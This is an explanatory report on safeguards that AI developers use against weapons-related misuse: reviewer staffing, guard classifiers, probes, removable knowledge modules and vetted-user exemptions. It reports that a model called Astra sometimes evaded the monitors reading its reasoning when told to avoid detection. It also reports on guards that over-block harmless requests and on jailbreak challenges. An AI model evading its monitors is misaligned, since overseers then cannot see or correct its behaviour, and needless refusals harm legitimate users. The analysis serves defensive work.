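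Government testers help find weaknesses before and after release, and at critical times have been in daily contact with Anthropic. NNSA's experts supplied the indicators for the nuclear classifier. Neither group is known to review users' conversations, which remains the job of the company or its customers. At Microsoft, for example, authorised employees assess flagged content from its Azure OpenAI service when the software's confidence is too low or the context is complicated. The Frontier Model Forum thinks people may judge ambiguous cases better than software, but notes that human review is slow, hard to expand and raises privacy concerns.

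Some of the work needs cover day and night. OpenAI's internal monitors page staff who can stop a task in progress, and the company runs a 24-hour rapid-response programme. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays. A developer that wanted a specialist constantly available in each of biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and computer security would need about 17 people. That number hardly depends on how many users the developer has, so the burden is greatest for small developers.

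### How many reviewers a service would need

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and its guard wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Reviewers read every flagged conversation, spending five minutes on each, and each reviewer can do this for six hours a day.

10,000,000 × 0.1% = 10,000 false alarms

10,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours

833 ÷ 6 = about 139 reviewers

With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the service would need about 14 reviewers on duty each day. If they each work five days out of seven, it would have to employ 40% more.

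| Share of conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Reviewers on duty | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 550,000 | 7,639 | 10,694 |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 528 | 739 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 139 | 194 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 69 | 97 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 14 | 19 |

Three of these rates come from real guards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier guard refused about 0.38% of harmless requests, which limited its practical use, as did the computing power it needed. The newer one refuses 0.05%. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the newer guard's first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges, which it passes to a second classifier. No company could afford to have people read them all. Anthropic doesn't need a person to approve each refusal, since the guard can block an answer by itself. Human judgement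 matters more when the developer is deciding whether to close an account or call the police.

The reviewers would also see very few real cases. If ten conversations a day were harmful and the guard caught all of them, the 139 reviewers would read about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every 14 working days, and people are bad at spotting things that rare.

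The developer would need fewer experts if it sorted the flags in two steps. Suppose general staff spent a minute on each of the 10,000 flags, using a list of indicators, and sent 5% to specialists who took 15 minutes each. The first step would need about 28 people and the second about 21. Only the specialists would have to know much about weapons, but they would never see a dangerous conversation that looked ordinary to the general staff.

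### When the guard is weaker than the generator

Developers can arrange the generator, the guard and the hazard knowledge in several ways.

| Design | What an ordinary user reaches | What a vetted user reaches | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard | A generator whose answers the guard can block | The same | In commercial use |
| Less restricted version | The guarded generator | The generator with fewer restrictions | In commercial use |
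| Removable module | A generator with the hazardous part deleted | The whole generator | Research models |
| Gated module | A generator that stops when the hazardous part switches on | The same generator, which continues | A proposal |

A separate guard has to read a lot of text quickly and cheaply, so developers usually make it much smaller than the generator. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that this leaves a *capability gap*, in which a powerful generator may understand and answer a disguised or very complicated request that the guard fails to flag. The gap would grow if developers improved their generators but kept their guards small to save money.

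In early 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get past a guard model and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four managed all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic cautioned that the guards it actually uses are smaller and might be easier to beat. Similarly, OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded the monitors that read its reasoning for signs that it is misbehaving.

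But a detector doesn't always need to know as much as the thing it checks, just as a cashier can spot a forged banknote without knowing how to make one. Anthropic's 2026 system suggests that some of the earlier weakness came from the older system judging questions and answers separately, so an answer in disguised terms could pass as harmless. A guard that read both together more than halved successful attacks but needed 50% more computing.

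Anthropic then put a low-compute probe in front of it. The probe reads the generator's internal activations, so it can use how the generator has processed a request. It screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, where a probe and an outside classifier together make the final decision. This cut the extra computing from 23.7% of the generator's own to about 1%. United Nations University reports that a probe and a small classifier together perform better than a larger classifier alone.

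Filtering the training data leaves less hazard knowledge in the generator for a probe to detect, so detection depends more on the outside guard. A filtered generator may still learn to refuse, however. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that small models that had learned little medicine could still do so.

### Models with removable knowledge

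Filtering training data gives a generator one fixed set of gaps in its knowledge. A developer that wanted one version for virologists and another for everyone else would have to train two models. Researchers are trying to get both versions from one model by controlling which weights learn from which text.

During training, a model predicts the next word of a text and then adjusts each weight slightly so that it would have predicted better. The *gradient* tells the training program which way to move each weight and by how much:

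new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

*Gradient routing* sets the gradient to zero for chosen weights when the training text is on a chosen subject, so only the other weights learn from that text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on Wikipedia and reserved some of its weights for biology, to separate it from other subjects. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For text labelled as another subject, the researchers switched those weights off, so the other weights learned to work without them. Any weight could learn from text without a clear label. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

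Gradient routing was less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering was. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With routing, the article mostly changes the weights that already specialise in biology, which the researchers later delete. This matters for staffing because accurate labels take expert time. Retraining the routed model until it matched an ordinary one at biology took 92 million tokens of text, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. Strict filtering did as well as routing on that test. Routing slowed general learning by about 6%.

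*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a group of extra neurons, called a *module*, for each subject. The team trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module left the model nearly as weak in that subject as if it had never been trained on it, with little effect on general performance. Further training on the deleted subject was about as ineffective at restoring the ability as it was for a model whose training data had excluded it.

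A simpler alternative to GRAM is to train a filtered model and then add a small *adapter* for each subject. This worked about as well for single subjects, but when the researchers used all the adapters together, performance fell in every subject, which did not happen with GRAM modules. When the researchers took the labels off half the data, GRAM also removed the chosen subjects more thoroughly than adapters or filtering.

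They repeated the comparison with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, scoring each by how long an ordinary model would have to train to match it. By that measure, having or lacking a module made a bigger difference in larger models. But larger models still knew more about a removed subject than smaller ones. The tests measured how well the models predict text and did not check whether they could help with a real project. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production version of Claude and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate.

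Wybitul's 2025 proposal would leave the virology module in place and use it as a detector. The generator would activate the module whenever it needed that knowledge, which would trigger a separate check of the user's credentials. A researcher with a confirmed affiliation would get the answer, and the generator would stop for anyone else. There would be no capability gap between detector and generator, because the detector would be part of the generator. The design was untested when he proposed it, and he notes that the module might activate at the wrong times.

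This would put recognition and production knowledge in the same weights, unlike a filtered generator with a separate guard. A thief who copied the generator would also get the module and could ignore the credential check. Deleting the module from the public version would prevent that but also remove the alarm. A developer using GRAM could instead keep the complete version on a few well-protected servers and run a version without the modules everywhere else.

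### Less restricted versions for vetted users

Today developers mostly give trusted users fewer restrictions on the same model. Anthropic lets some customers use Claude without its real-time guards when their work requires it. Staff vet each customer for legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. OpenAI has given a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced computer-security abilities and plans to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

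Everyone else gets a stricter version. On a test of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with security.

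An exempt customer's login is valuable to anyone the developer would refuse. Customers' software usually connects with an *API key*, a long code that works like a password, and a thief can use a copy without the owner noticing. Anthropic therefore requires exempt customers to meet security standards, monitors how they use Claude, and pays outside firms to search for leaked keys being sold. In its public report, Anthropic does not say how many customers are exempt or whether a vaccine laboratory's exemption would also lift the guard on chemistry. If it does, the exemption works more like a clearance than a compartment. Removable modules would allow finer divisions, which is Roland and colleagues' main argument for them.

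Monitoring may be weakest for the users with the most sensitive work. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might avoid detailed monitoring of users who handle classified information, because it would expose secrets. A developer would then have to rely on security staff at the users' organisation to catch an insider, as the CIA did with Ames.

### Where the comparison with cleared staff fails

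A disloyal expert can pass on only what they remember or manage to take with them, but a stolen copy of a guard's weights includes everything the guard learned. The developer may not notice the theft because its own copy is still there. Copying also helps the developer, which can put a new guard on every server at once, while an agency may wait eight months for one new person's clearance.

Updating a guard is quick too. Anthropic tested this by having a language model write variations on the earlier half of a set of attacks, then retraining the guard on them. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and testing another hour or two, though releasing the new guard could take days. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share of harmless material that the guard blocked also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

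The people who run a guard model can be bribed, although the model itself has no debts or grievances and so will never offer its secrets for sale as Ames did. Anthropic's bounty programme gives some idea of what those people's knowledge is worth. It pays outsiders up to $26,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past the guard on nearly any question in a subject. Anthropic compares this with about 50 hours of skilled work, or $520 an hour. An employee who already knew a weak spot could sell it without doing that work. The company watches black markets for signs that jailbreaks sell for more than it pays.

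One guard also makes the same mistake in every conversation. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers and each request goes to a different human reviewer, who has a 5% chance of missing the danger. If the reviewers judge independently, the chance of getting all ten is

0.05^10 = about 1 in 10 trillion

A universal jailbreak could get all ten past the guard, and anyone who read about it online could use it until the developer fixed the flaw. In 2025 Anthropic expected such techniques to be publicly available for its guarded models on no more than one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. It argued that short gaps would matter less because a weapons project would need help for weeks or months. It was less confident about threats where a few answers would be enough. A technical failure could also switch the guard off for everyone at once, which Anthropic considers worse than a public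 jailbreak.

Developers can test a guard far more thoroughly than an agency can test a person. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to get past versions of its newer system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. A human reviewer given 72 test cases a day would need about 11 years to judge that many, and would soon realise they were being tested. Developers can also replay old attacks after every change, as OpenAI does, to check that a fix hasn't reopened an earlier gap.

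The results still cover only attacks the testers thought of or their software generated. An experienced reviewer might notice something odd about a request and ask a colleague, even without being able to name the danger. Testing also creates more hazard knowledge to protect, because the developer must record every attack that worked in order to try it again.
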